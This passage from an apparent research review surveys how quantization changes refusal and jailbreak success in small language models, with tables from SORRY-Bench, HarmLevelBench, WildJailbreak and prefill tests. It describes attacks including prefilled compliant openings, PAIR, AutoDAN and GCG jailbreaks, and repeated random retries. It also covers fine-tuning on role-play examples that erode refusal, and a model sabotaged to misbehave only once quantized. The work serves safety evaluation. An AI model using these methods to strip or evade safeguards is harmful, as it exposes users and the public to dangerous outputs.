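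In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared AWQ with plain 4-bit rounding (INT4, round-to-nearest in groups of 128 weights) on two Qwen3 models. They put five worked examples before each SORRY-Bench request and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge whether the reply fulfilled the request. For the smaller model, they also marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

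| Version | Qwen3-4B: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 59.8% | 3.8% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 77.6% | 42.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, the INT4 build fulfilled 13 more of the 300 requests than the original did (4.3 percentage points), and the AWQ build fulfilled 11 fewer (3.7 points). Neither change is strong evidence by itself. The 24-request difference between the two builds is stronger evidence, because it would be about three standard deviations from zero even if a fifth of the labels differed at random.

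The three models ranked in the same order on a test of requests for deceptive behaviour. The original Qwen3-4B complied with 42.7% of them, the AWQ build with 45.3% and the INT4 build with 53.7%.

The larger gap on Qwen3-1.7B is harder to interpret. In the INT4 build, the shares of fulfilled requests and incoherent replies add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of replies were counted as both. That overlap is almost as large as the 20.9-point rise in fulfilled requests over the original model. The judge may have accepted repetitive text as an answer, in which case plain rounding damaged the model's coherence more than its refusal. AWQ kept most replies coherent at the same nominal bit width.

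The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, the original Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of 426 SORRY-Bench requests and the INT4 build with 44.1%, a difference of 8.2 points instead of 4.3.

### NF4 changes many labels but has little net effect

In earlier tests of NF4, Abbas and colleagues found that refusal fell in four of eight very small models, while Prosvirnin and colleagues found no drop in four larger ones.

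Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested six more models on 100 harmful prompts. They ran the original and quantized versions in the same software, with the official chat templates and greedy decoding. They report the share of prompts whose label changed and the share that went from refusal to compliance. They don't list the share that became refusals, which is the first figure minus the second.

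| Model | 8 bits: refusals lost | Gained | NF4: refusals lost | Gained | Net change with NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Across the six models, NF4 removed 34 refusals and added 46. Llama-3.2-1B, which Li and colleagues single out for its 21 changed labels, refused more often after quantization. They describe the smaller models as severely degraded, based on the lost refusals and the total number of changes, but the net figures don't support that description.

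The gain may not be real either. The keyword rule counted any reply containing words such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, so a helpful answer with a warning would qualify. The replies also stopped after 64 tokens. With only 100 prompts, a net change of a few points could easily be chance. The 5 to 16 split in Llama-3.2-1B would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but one such result isn't surprising among 12 comparisons.

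Still, these results show no collapse in refusal like the one Kadadekar's audit found with AWQ and GPTQ, although both studies tested Llama-3.2-1B. This isn't a replication, because NF4 is a different method and the prompts also differ. But the results do show that storing that model's weights in 4 bits needn't remove most of its refusals.

### Ten training examples can outweigh the choice of method

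QLoRA builds on NF4 but also trains small added matrices, and that training can do far more damage than the rounding. Chen and colleagues measured how the effect depends on the examples. They used three sets of ten:

- Benign examples were ordinary conversations from UltraChat.
- Indirectly harmful examples paired harmless instructions with replies that encouraged the model to comply with anything, often through role-play.
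- Directly harmful examples paired harmful instructions with harmful answers.

The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for the original Gemma-7B. The 4-bit builds gave these results:

| Model and method | Benign | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
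| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-7B, AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-7B, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-7B, QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives different figures for some cells, including 83.7% instead of 71.2% for LLM-QAT on Llama with directly harmful examples.)

Replacing benign examples with harmful ones raised the rate by 22 to 66 points, while going from 8 bits to 4 with the same examples never raised it by more than 10. The indirect examples did more damage than the direct ones in every Gemma build, even though none of their instructions was harmful. A developer who removed only harmful instructions from the training data would miss the indirect examples.

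Chen and colleagues conclude that AQLM is safer than AWQ, but they compare AQLM's result on plain requests with AWQ's result under the attack that varies the sampling settings. On the same test, AWQ is within 2 points of AQLM and LLM-QAT at 4 bits, and only QLoRA differs clearly from the others. QLoRA's training is a more likely cause of this difference than its number format, NF4, which had little net effect on its own in Li and colleagues' tests.

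Chen and colleagues call all of these examples "quantization-assisting" data and treat AWQ as having none. AWQ does use sample text but, like GPTQ, only to match the original model's outputs on it. If the sample included a harmful request, the method would still try to match the original model's internal response, and a closer match should help preserve the refusal. In QLoRA and LLM-QAT, however, the examples can pull the model away from its original behaviour. A harmful calibration sample should therefore be much less dangerous for GPTQ or AWQ than a harmful training set is for QLoRA, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

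## Are quantized models easier to jailbreak?

Some quantized models comply with more jailbreaks than their originals, and others comply with fewer. In Kaya's tests of three small models, one 4-bit build complied more often than its original when its reply opened with compliant wording, and another complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than its original.

There are two ways in which a build can give more harmful answers to jailbreaks. It may have become more willing to answer harmful requests however the user words them, or the disguise itself may have become more effective. To tell these apart, a researcher needs each model's compliance rate on plain requests (P) as well as on jailbreaks (J). The extra success that jailbreaks gain from quantization is then

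(J_build − P_build) − (J_original − P_original).

Suppose a model complies with 2% of plain harmful requests and 30% of jailbreaks, and its quantized version complies with 8% and 36%. Jailbreaks succeed 6 points more often on the quantized version, but disguising a request adds 28 points in both models. The quantized version has therefore lost some of its ordinary refusal without becoming more susceptible to the disguise. A study can't show this if it reports only the compliance rate on jailbreaks or combines both kinds of prompt in one rate.

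### Mixed results in 2024

In April 2024, the first version of *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar et al.) reported that quantization made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The abstract of the September revision instead reports that quantization has "variable effects", while fine-tuning generally raises the success rate of jailbreaks. The tests covered Mistral, Llama, Qwen and MosaicML models.

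Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, tested one model, Vicuna-13B, in more detail. They wrote 56 harmful questions, on seven topics at eight levels of severity, and asked each one plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the share of questions that received a harmful answer, according to human labels. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG are automated attacks that adapt their prompts to a particular model. The "repeated" column gives results for attacks adapted to the AWQ build, while the "reused" columns give results for prompts made for the original model.

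| Prompt | Original | AWQ, repeated | AWQ, reused | GPTQ, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Misleading context | 30.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Role play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| PAP | 80.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

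The AWQ build answered 25 of the plain questions and the original answered 19, but no jailbreak worked better on the build. The rise on plain questions could be chance. If seven answers had become harmful and one had become harmless, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization may increase vulnerability to some attacks aimed directly at the quantized model. For PAIR, that conclusion depends on automatic scoring. PAIR succeeded 55 times on the build and 52 times on the original according to a keyword rule, but 48 and 53 times according to human labels.

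The success rates of reused prompts are better evidence of how much the two models differ than of which one is safer, although Belkhiter and colleagues interpret the low rates as greater resistance. AutoDAN's prompts had worked on the original model for all 56 questions, so any change to the model could only lower the rate. Some of the prompts would fail even on a build that was equally safe overall. When the researchers repeated the attack on the AWQ build itself, AutoDAN's success rate was 92.9%, compared with 71.4% for the reused prompts.

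GCG was 27 points less successful on the AWQ build, even when repeated. Belkhiter and colleagues class GCG as a "universal" attack, meaning that one result can be used for many questions. If a single search supplied the prompts for all 56 questions, one unlucky search could explain the whole drop.

Vicuna is also a poor model for detecting lost refusals, because the original model already answered a third of the plain questions. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the models that never had explicit safety training. The study tested 17 models against a low-effort attack in which a user sends 25 randomly altered versions of each of the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench. This raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 points in the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, which have safety training. The more aggressively a model's weights were quantized, the less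 safe it tended to be.

Repeated attempts can turn a small change in refusal rate into a large change in the chance of a jailbreak. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 40%. At 4% per attempt, it is 64%. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly marked 1% of replies as successes, it would report at least one false success for 22% of prompts. Vega and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the share of compliant replies passed a threshold, which they set using 1,220 human-checked samples. Belkhiter and colleagues didn't measure the effect of random retries, so the two studies could both be right.

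### Two 4-bit builds that changed in opposite directions

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two situations. The main builds used MLX's default 4-bit format, which applies round-to-nearest quantization to groups of 64 weights.

The first situation was the prefill test, which used 562 plain harmful requests and eight prefilled tokens. The prefilled words came from a copy of each model without its refusal direction, so the original and its builds all continued the same text. Kaya also ran the requests with two prefilled tokens and with none.

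In the second, the models received jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote the openings of their replies themselves. Kaya used 200 of these prompts for exploration, then 400 different ones to confirm the results. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them and predicted the direction of the result in the confirmatory jailbreak test. These plans are recorded in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to ask Kaya for the record.

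The table shows the change in compliance rate at 4 bits, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | +2.7* | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| With two tokens prefilled | +6.8* | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| With eight tokens prefilled | +6.2* | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| 400 held-out jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3* | +3.8 |

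The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24 of the 562 plain requests, while the original complied with 9, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. With eight tokens of the response prefilled, the difference was 6.2 points, or 3.5 points larger. Kaya planned to test whether the effect depends on the length of the prefill but doesn't report the result, so those 3.5 points may be noise.

The increase also depended on the prefilled words. When Kaya replaced them with the generic opening "Sure, here is", the increase fell to 4.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction.

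By contrast, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer of the held-out jailbreak prompts than the original did (34.8% versus 45.0%). It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The drop was nearly the same when Kaya allowed replies three times as long, and it was 7.2 points when Llama Guard, the second judge, scored the replies. The 8-bit build showed no significant change.

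The results for Qwen3-4B show why the second set of prompts was necessary. On the 200 exploratory prompts, its 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 5,000 tests. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and not significant after correction. Kaya had compared six builds on the exploratory prompts, and the largest of several differences tend to be partly due to chance. A small increase is still plausible, since the 95% interval on the new prompts runs from +0.2 to +7.5 points.

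Kaya also used SORRY-Bench, which includes each request in its original wording and in several rewritten forms, and found no sign that quantization makes disguising a request more effective. Across all wordings, compliance at 4 bits rose by 3.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 3.8 in Qwen3-4B, and fell by 5.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. The compliance gap between rewritten and original requests changed by +2.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B, +1.0 for Llama-3.2-3B and −1.5 for Qwen3-4B. None of these changes in the gap differs significantly from zero, although the intervals for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B extend to about 8 points.

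A user who retries may still have an advantage with some quantized builds. Kaya sampled three replies per prompt, with the eight tokens prefilled, and found that the replies' labels varied more between attempts in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B than in the original model. Kaya found no clear difference for Llama-3.2-3B.

These results apply to particular builds. Kaya attributes both shifts to the specific pattern of rounding error, and Q4_K_M builds of the same two models showed no significant shift. The jailbreak results also lack human labels, and the judge missed much of the harm in the prefill test, where Kaya could check its verdicts.

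### Why fewer successful jailbreaks needn't mean a safer model

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B resisted more jailbreaks partly because it had become more likely to refuse any request that looked like one, even a harmless one. Kaya tested this with 210 harmless WildJailbreak requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and with XSTest's plainly worded safe requests. The table shows how many each model refused, fully or partly.

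| Model | Jailbreak style: original | 4-bit | Plain wording: original | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6% | 7.6% | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5% | 15.2% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 12.4% | 17.6% | 18.8% |

The Llama build's refusal rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in jailbreak style, but stayed about the same on plainly worded ones. A user with a legitimate request that involves role play, for example, might now get a refusal.

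A simple model separates greater caution from better judgement. Suppose the model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses the prompt if the score is above a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between the two averages is

d' = Φ⁻¹(compliance with harmless prompts) − Φ⁻¹(compliance with harmful prompts),

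where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A larger d' means the model is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more of both and leaves d' unchanged.

The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 90.5% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak style and 45.0% of the harmful ones, a distance of 1.31 − (−0.13) = 1.44 standard deviations. The 4-bit build complied with 84.8% and 34.8%, a distance of 1.03 − (−0.39) = 1.42. In this model, quantization lowered the threshold for refusing by about 0.27 standard deviations but barely changed the ability to recognize harm.

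The calculation is rough, because Kaya counted partial answers as compliance for harmful prompts and as refusals for harmless ones. The comparison on harmless prompts was also exploratory. It depends on 22 changed labels, 17 of them new refusals, and Kaya didn't correct for multiple tests.

Qwen3-4B seems to have changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit build refused far fewer harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and may have complied with slightly more of the harmful ones. Counting only successful jailbreaks would make the Llama build look safer and the Qwen3 build less safe, even though both may have changed mainly in how readily they refuse requests in general.

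The extra caution can also depend on whether the model writes the start of its own reply. When Kaya prefilled "Sure, here is" on the same 400 jailbreak prompts, the difference between the 4-bit Llama build and its original shrank from −10.3 points to a nonsignificant −1.3. The prefill also raised the original's compliance, so the two differences aren't fully comparable. Still, the build's added resistance appears to come from how it opens a reply, and it gives no clear protection when the opening is prefilled.

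Kaya points out that prefill isn't a realistic threat from someone who has the model's files, because that person can remove the safety training directly. Prefill is more useful as a measure of how firmly refusal holds. Resistance to jailbreak prompts matters most when users can only send messages, as in an app that runs a quantized model for them.

### Lower bit widths and other attacks

Kaya's builds all had 4 bits or more. Park, Kim and Lee's *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026) offers some evidence about 2 bits. They prefilled the replies of GGUF builds with compliant openings and, according to Kaya's summary, found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Their subtitle describes the problem as damage to "chat format safety", the protection that comes from marking the user's turn as separate from the model's.

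Quantization can damage a model's handling of this format even at 4 bits. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop after its answer and made up a user message. The original model never did this. But the MXFP4 build was no more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply after a prefill, so damage to format handling doesn't always weaken refusal.

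Agnihotri and colleagues searched for text that, when added to a request, would make a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B comply while the original model refused. On 426 requests that they hadn't used in the search, the text raised the 4-bit build's compliance by only 2.1 percentage points, or nine requests, and lowered the original's by 3.3 points. The gap between the two models grew by 5.4 points, mostly because the original refused more often, so an attacker would gain little from the text.

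Kadadekar's audit reports each build's refusal rates only for its 120 jailbreak prompts and 100 plain requests combined. The largest drop was in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 150 fewer prompts than its baseline by the keyword count. It must therefore have refused at least 30 fewer plain requests and at least 50 fewer jailbreak prompts.

Labels are also less certain for jailbreaks than for plain requests. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 86.1% of replies to the jailbreak prompts and 91.1% of replies to the plain ones. Much of their disagreement was over replies that combined harmful content with a disclaimer, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged more strictly.

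All of these tests used single messages. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 139*, a self-published project report, covers 10,600 conversations in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a harmful answer. The main part combines four models, six quantization levels, eight strategies and 50 harmful goals. The report describes a strong result, with significant statistical tests for all eight strategies. But these are analyses of variance, which can show that some quantization levels differ, not that each reduction in bits makes a model easier to jailbreak. One badly damaged level could produce a significant result.

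*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a malicious developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. This is deliberate sabotage, whereas the other studies measured side effects of quantizing models that nobody had tampered with.

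## Why can two copies with equally large rounding errors behave differently?

The size of the rounding error can't explain why the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B that Kaya tested changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued more harmful replies after a prefill, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. Rounding had changed the weights by almost the same amount in both, about 9.4% of their size in the median matrix of Qwen2.5-3B and 9.3% in that of Llama-3.2-3B.

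Any disturbance of that size may shift a given model in the same direction, toward either more refusal or less. A test of one 4-bit build would then also apply to other 4-bit builds of the same model. Alternatively, the direction may depend on which weights were rounded up and which were rounded down, in which case every build needs its own test.

### How the pattern can matter

Suppose a tiny model refuses a request whenever its margin, 10w₁ − 10w₂, is above zero. With weights of 0.34 and 0.31, the margin is 0.3 and the model refuses. Three equally large rounding errors, each changing both weights by 0.02, affect the margin differently. If rounding lowers w₁ and raises w₂, the margin falls to −0.1 and the model complies. If rounding does the reverse, the margin rises to 0.7. If it raises both weights, the margin stays at 0.3.

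The same reasoning holds approximately for billions of weights, as long as the errors are small. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of social bias in quantized models, gives the change in a margin m as

change in m ≈ ∇m · E,

where E lists the rounding errors and ∇m lists how strongly the margin depends on each weight. If the errors have nothing to do with ∇m, most of the products cancel. A random error across N weights typically changes the margin by 1/√N of what a perfectly aligned error of the same size would. For 3 billion weights, √N is about 55,000, so even a cosine of 0.00005 between the error and ∇m would have nearly three times the typical random effect. Nobody could see such a slight alignment by looking at the size of the errors.

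*QuantiBias* treats the change in the margin as random, with an average near zero. That may hold across many possible rounding errors, but each build has only one. Similar prompts probably depend on the weights in similar ways, so a single error can shift the margin in the same direction for many of them.

### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

Kaya tested the two explanations by building models with artificial errors of the same size. For each weight matrix W that the 4-bit build rounds, E is the rounded matrix minus the original. Kaya stored all the test models in 16 bits:

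- **W + E** has the same weights as the real build, up to small numerical differences, and checks that the procedure works.
- **The mirror, W − E,** reverses the sign of every error.
- **Three shuffled builds** rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each group keeps the same errors on different weights.
- **Three Gaussian builds** replace the errors with normally distributed noise, scaled so that each row changes by the same overall amount.

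The table shows the shift from the original in percentage points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the shift is in harmful replies on the 562 prefilled requests. For Llama-3.2-3B, it is in compliance on the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
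| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and the shifts from random errors averaged close to zero, as the first-order formula predicts. Kaya ran four such controls in Qwen3-4B, which had shown no significant shift after a prefill, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

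The check on W + E nearly failed because it first used too few prompts. On the first 150, adding E to W moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build. Kaya reran the check on all 562 prompts and got the closer match shown in the table.

### Half the error and twice the error

Kaya also scaled the real rounding error E and added it to the original weights W, making models of the form W + aE, where a = 1 is the real build and a = −1 is the mirror. The table also shows the rise in perplexity, calculated from Kaya's likelihoods for the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

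| a | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Rise in perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: shift | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 14% | +3.7 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | +2.7 | 3% | −5.8 | 0.5% |
| 1 | +6.2 | 15% | −10.3 | 4% |
| 2 | +10.7 | 135% | −17.8 | 25% |

The shift changes roughly linearly with the size of the error, by +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. A larger error with the same pattern therefore produces a larger shift, but an error with a different pattern can produce no shift or one in the opposite direction.

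Perplexity behaves differently, because the real error and its mirror both raise it. It also falls away much faster as the error shrinks. Halving Llama-3.2-3B's error removed almost all of the rise in perplexity but left more than half of the shift in compliance. (No ordinary quantization program produces these half-size and double-size errors, and the doubled builds are badly damaged models.)

### Is the real error more than another random draw?

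Under Kaya's decision rule, a shift counts as the model's lean if the random controls significantly move the model in the same direction as the real build does and the mirror doesn't reverse the shift. It counts as specific to the rounding error if the mirror significantly reverses it, or if the random controls' average doesn't differ significantly from zero and the real build differs significantly from that average.

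Both shifts were specific in the last way. The real build was 5.8 points above the random average in Qwen2.5-3B and 9.1 points below it in Llama-3.2-3B. Neither mirror was significant by itself (95% intervals of −6.0 to 0.0 and −0.2 to +7.8).

Each mirror differs clearly from its real build, so the shift can be split into two parts. Half the difference between the real build's shift and the mirror's is the part that changes sign with the error, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. For Qwen2.5-3B, the first part is +4.6 points and the second is +1.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, they are −7.0 and −3.3. So up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift could come from a general tendency to refuse more when something disturbs its weights.

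The rule's comparison with the random controls has a weakness. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of the six random builds, and another six could have a different average. The six results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build is only 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. If such results follow a normal distribution, a seventh random build would be at least that far from the mean about 15% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probability is about 5%. Kaya also chose these two cases because they had shown large shifts, which makes an extreme value less surprising.

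The shuffled and Gaussian builds of Llama-3.2-3B also differ from each other. The shuffled builds shift by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and the Gaussian builds by an average of +2.5. Some property that shuffling preserves, such as the set of error sizes within each group, may make this model refuse more, but three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

The controls are therefore good evidence that Qwen2.5-3B has no strong tendency of its own to shift toward compliance or refusal. They don't show that rounding is worse than random damage of the same size, especially in Llama-3.2-3B, where one Gaussian build shifted compliance by 6.5 points. A real rounding error may be just another pattern with its own effect. Either way, a tester can't infer one build's result from the size of its error.

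### Other quantizers on the same two models

Other quantization methods produce real errors with other patterns. Kaya ran several of them on the same prompts:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

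AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, even though it used the same storage format as the default build. Q4_K_M reproduced neither shift. It changed the labels of 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

The extra storage in Q4_K_M doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-3B stayed steady. An MLX build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight, yet it shifted the model by 4.1 points. A mixed MLX build with some matrices at 6 bits shifted it by 8.0 points. The difference in software is also an unlikely cause, because the 16-bit models gave similar results in llama.cpp and MLX.

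Llama-3.2-3B fits the idea of unrelated patterns less well. The errors of MXFP4 and plain rounding have a median cosine of only 0.07, but both made the model comply less. If effects add up linearly, the part of the MXFP4 error that matches plain rounding would account for a shift of about −0.6 points (0.07 × 1.27 × −7.2, where 1.27 adjusts for the larger MXFP4 error and −7.2 is the slope). The other 15 points would have to come from the rest of the error. GPTQ's error has a cosine of 0.32 with plain rounding, which by the same estimate accounts for about half of its −5.2 points. The agreement among the three formats could be chance, but a partial lean toward lower compliance would also produce it. The AWQ and Q4_K_M results are evidence against a lean that applies to every kind of error.

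### Borderline answers change first

Even if the rounding error is equally large on every prompt, only some answers will change. These are the answers that the original model preferred to the alternatives by a small enough margin. Most of the evidence comes from choices between fixed options, where a researcher can measure the margin directly.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. For questions with fixed options, it measured uncertainty as the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). If there are three options and the two less likely ones have equal probability, a score of 0.33 means the most likely option has about 91% of the probability, and 0.66 means it has about 75%.

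Quantization changed 10% to 20% of answers with an uncertainty score above 0.66, but less than 2% of those with a score below 0.33 on most question sets. Hua and colleagues also used preference training to make models less certain before quantization, and more answers then changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes.

Changes can be even more concentrated in the questions where the original model was less confident. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines Clef-flash, a model built to choose between given answers. Questions on which the original gave its top answer less than 70% probability made up 16.3% of the test but accounted for 90% of the changed answers with Q4_K_M and 86% with NVFP4. With NVFP4, answers to these questions were therefore about 30 times as likely to change as answers to the others. NVFP4 still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers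 that the original had given with at least 90% confidence.

The closest test for refusals is Razan and Shivam's *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). According to Kaya's summary, they compared real 4-bit errors with isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction in weight space, and looked at the margin of the reply's first token. The refusals lost were those with the smallest margins in the original model. Real rounding caused more flips than the noise model predicted.

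Some inputs may also be sensitive to rounding whichever method is used. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on samples of web text. The errors of the two methods in a pair had an average correlation of 0.82, so different methods tended to do badly on the same texts. This is compatible with Kaya's results, because two methods can affect the same replies but change them in opposite directions.

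Margins can also explain why one behaviour survives quantization while another deteriorates in the same copy. In *QuantiBias*, refusals of openly harmful requests stayed intact as precision fell, but bias in open-ended answers worsened. *QuantiBias* suggests that the refusals held up because safety training rewards them directly, which gives them wide margins.

A high refusal rate before quantization doesn't show how wide the margins behind those refusals are, so it doesn't reliably predict how many will survive. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit despite its high refusal rate before quantization, though a change of software may have contributed. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues that failures before quantization do reveal fragility in agents, which are language models that call software tools. After quantization, the agents mostly made more of the mistakes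 they already made, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

### Do margins shrink, or do they move?

The simplest account treats quantization as random noise added to each margin. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different one in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, by amounts that depend on the kind of decision. Their fit has the form

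m' ≈ c·m + b,

where m is the original margin, m' is the margin after quantization, c is the shrinkage and b is an offset that applies to every prompt.

Shrinkage makes a decision easier to reverse but can't reverse it alone, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 leaves it positive. Suppose each margin is multiplied by c = 0.8 and then shifted by b = −0.5. A refusal with a margin of 2 falls to 1.1 and remains a refusal, while one with a margin of 0.5 falls to −0.1 and becomes compliance. Every refusal with a margin between 0 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 becomes compliance, and no compliant answer becomes a refusal. An offset can therefore explain a net change in one direction more easily than noise with an average of zero can.

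Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested this account on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options. A straight line fitted the margins well after rounding and predicted the share of changed decisions on new items to within 1.1 percentage points. But rounding had added an offset to the margins rather than shrinking them. The result may not carry over to chat models, because Laya doesn't write replies and most of its test items were synthetic.

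In Hua and colleagues' tests, quantization made some answers more certain and others less, and the overall distribution of uncertainty hardly changed. This is also evidence that quantization doesn't pull most margins towards zero, since that should make models less certain overall.

Kaya's mirror builds indirectly test whether the shift in refusal is an offset or shrinkage. An offset caused by a particular pattern of errors should change sign in the mirror, but shrinkage caused by general damage should not. In both models, the larger part of the shift changed sign, so an offset fits better. However, Kaya didn't fit margins, and one mirror per model is weak evidence.

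The noise model also errs in both directions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies it to quantized reward models, which score replies so that a developer can train another model to prefer the better ones. The noise model predicted too many reversed preferences for the reward models, but too few in two of six tests in which language models acted as judges. Razan and Shivam also found that it predicted too few. So no single noise level or shrinkage factor will predict the damage for every model and task.

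A tester can still use the original model's margins to find borderline requests, where most changes should occur. The tester has to run the quantized copy to learn whether it has shifted toward refusing or complying.

### The refusal direction stays, but the activations move

Even if refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, the measurements give little support for the idea that quantization weakens refusal by rotating that direction. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original direction and the one in 8-bit and AWQ builds, which means it rotated by less than about 8 degrees. The direction also barely rotated in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, and the amount of rotation didn't distinguish the builds that had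 lost refusals from the others.

A model's internal state can move along the refusal direction even when the direction itself stays the same. Kaya therefore measured the projection, which is how far the state lies along the original model's refusal direction just before writing begins. A lower projection should mean weaker refusal.

| Build and prompts | Change in projection | Shift in compliance, in points |
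|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, prefill | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4, prefill | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | −1.42 | −2.3 |
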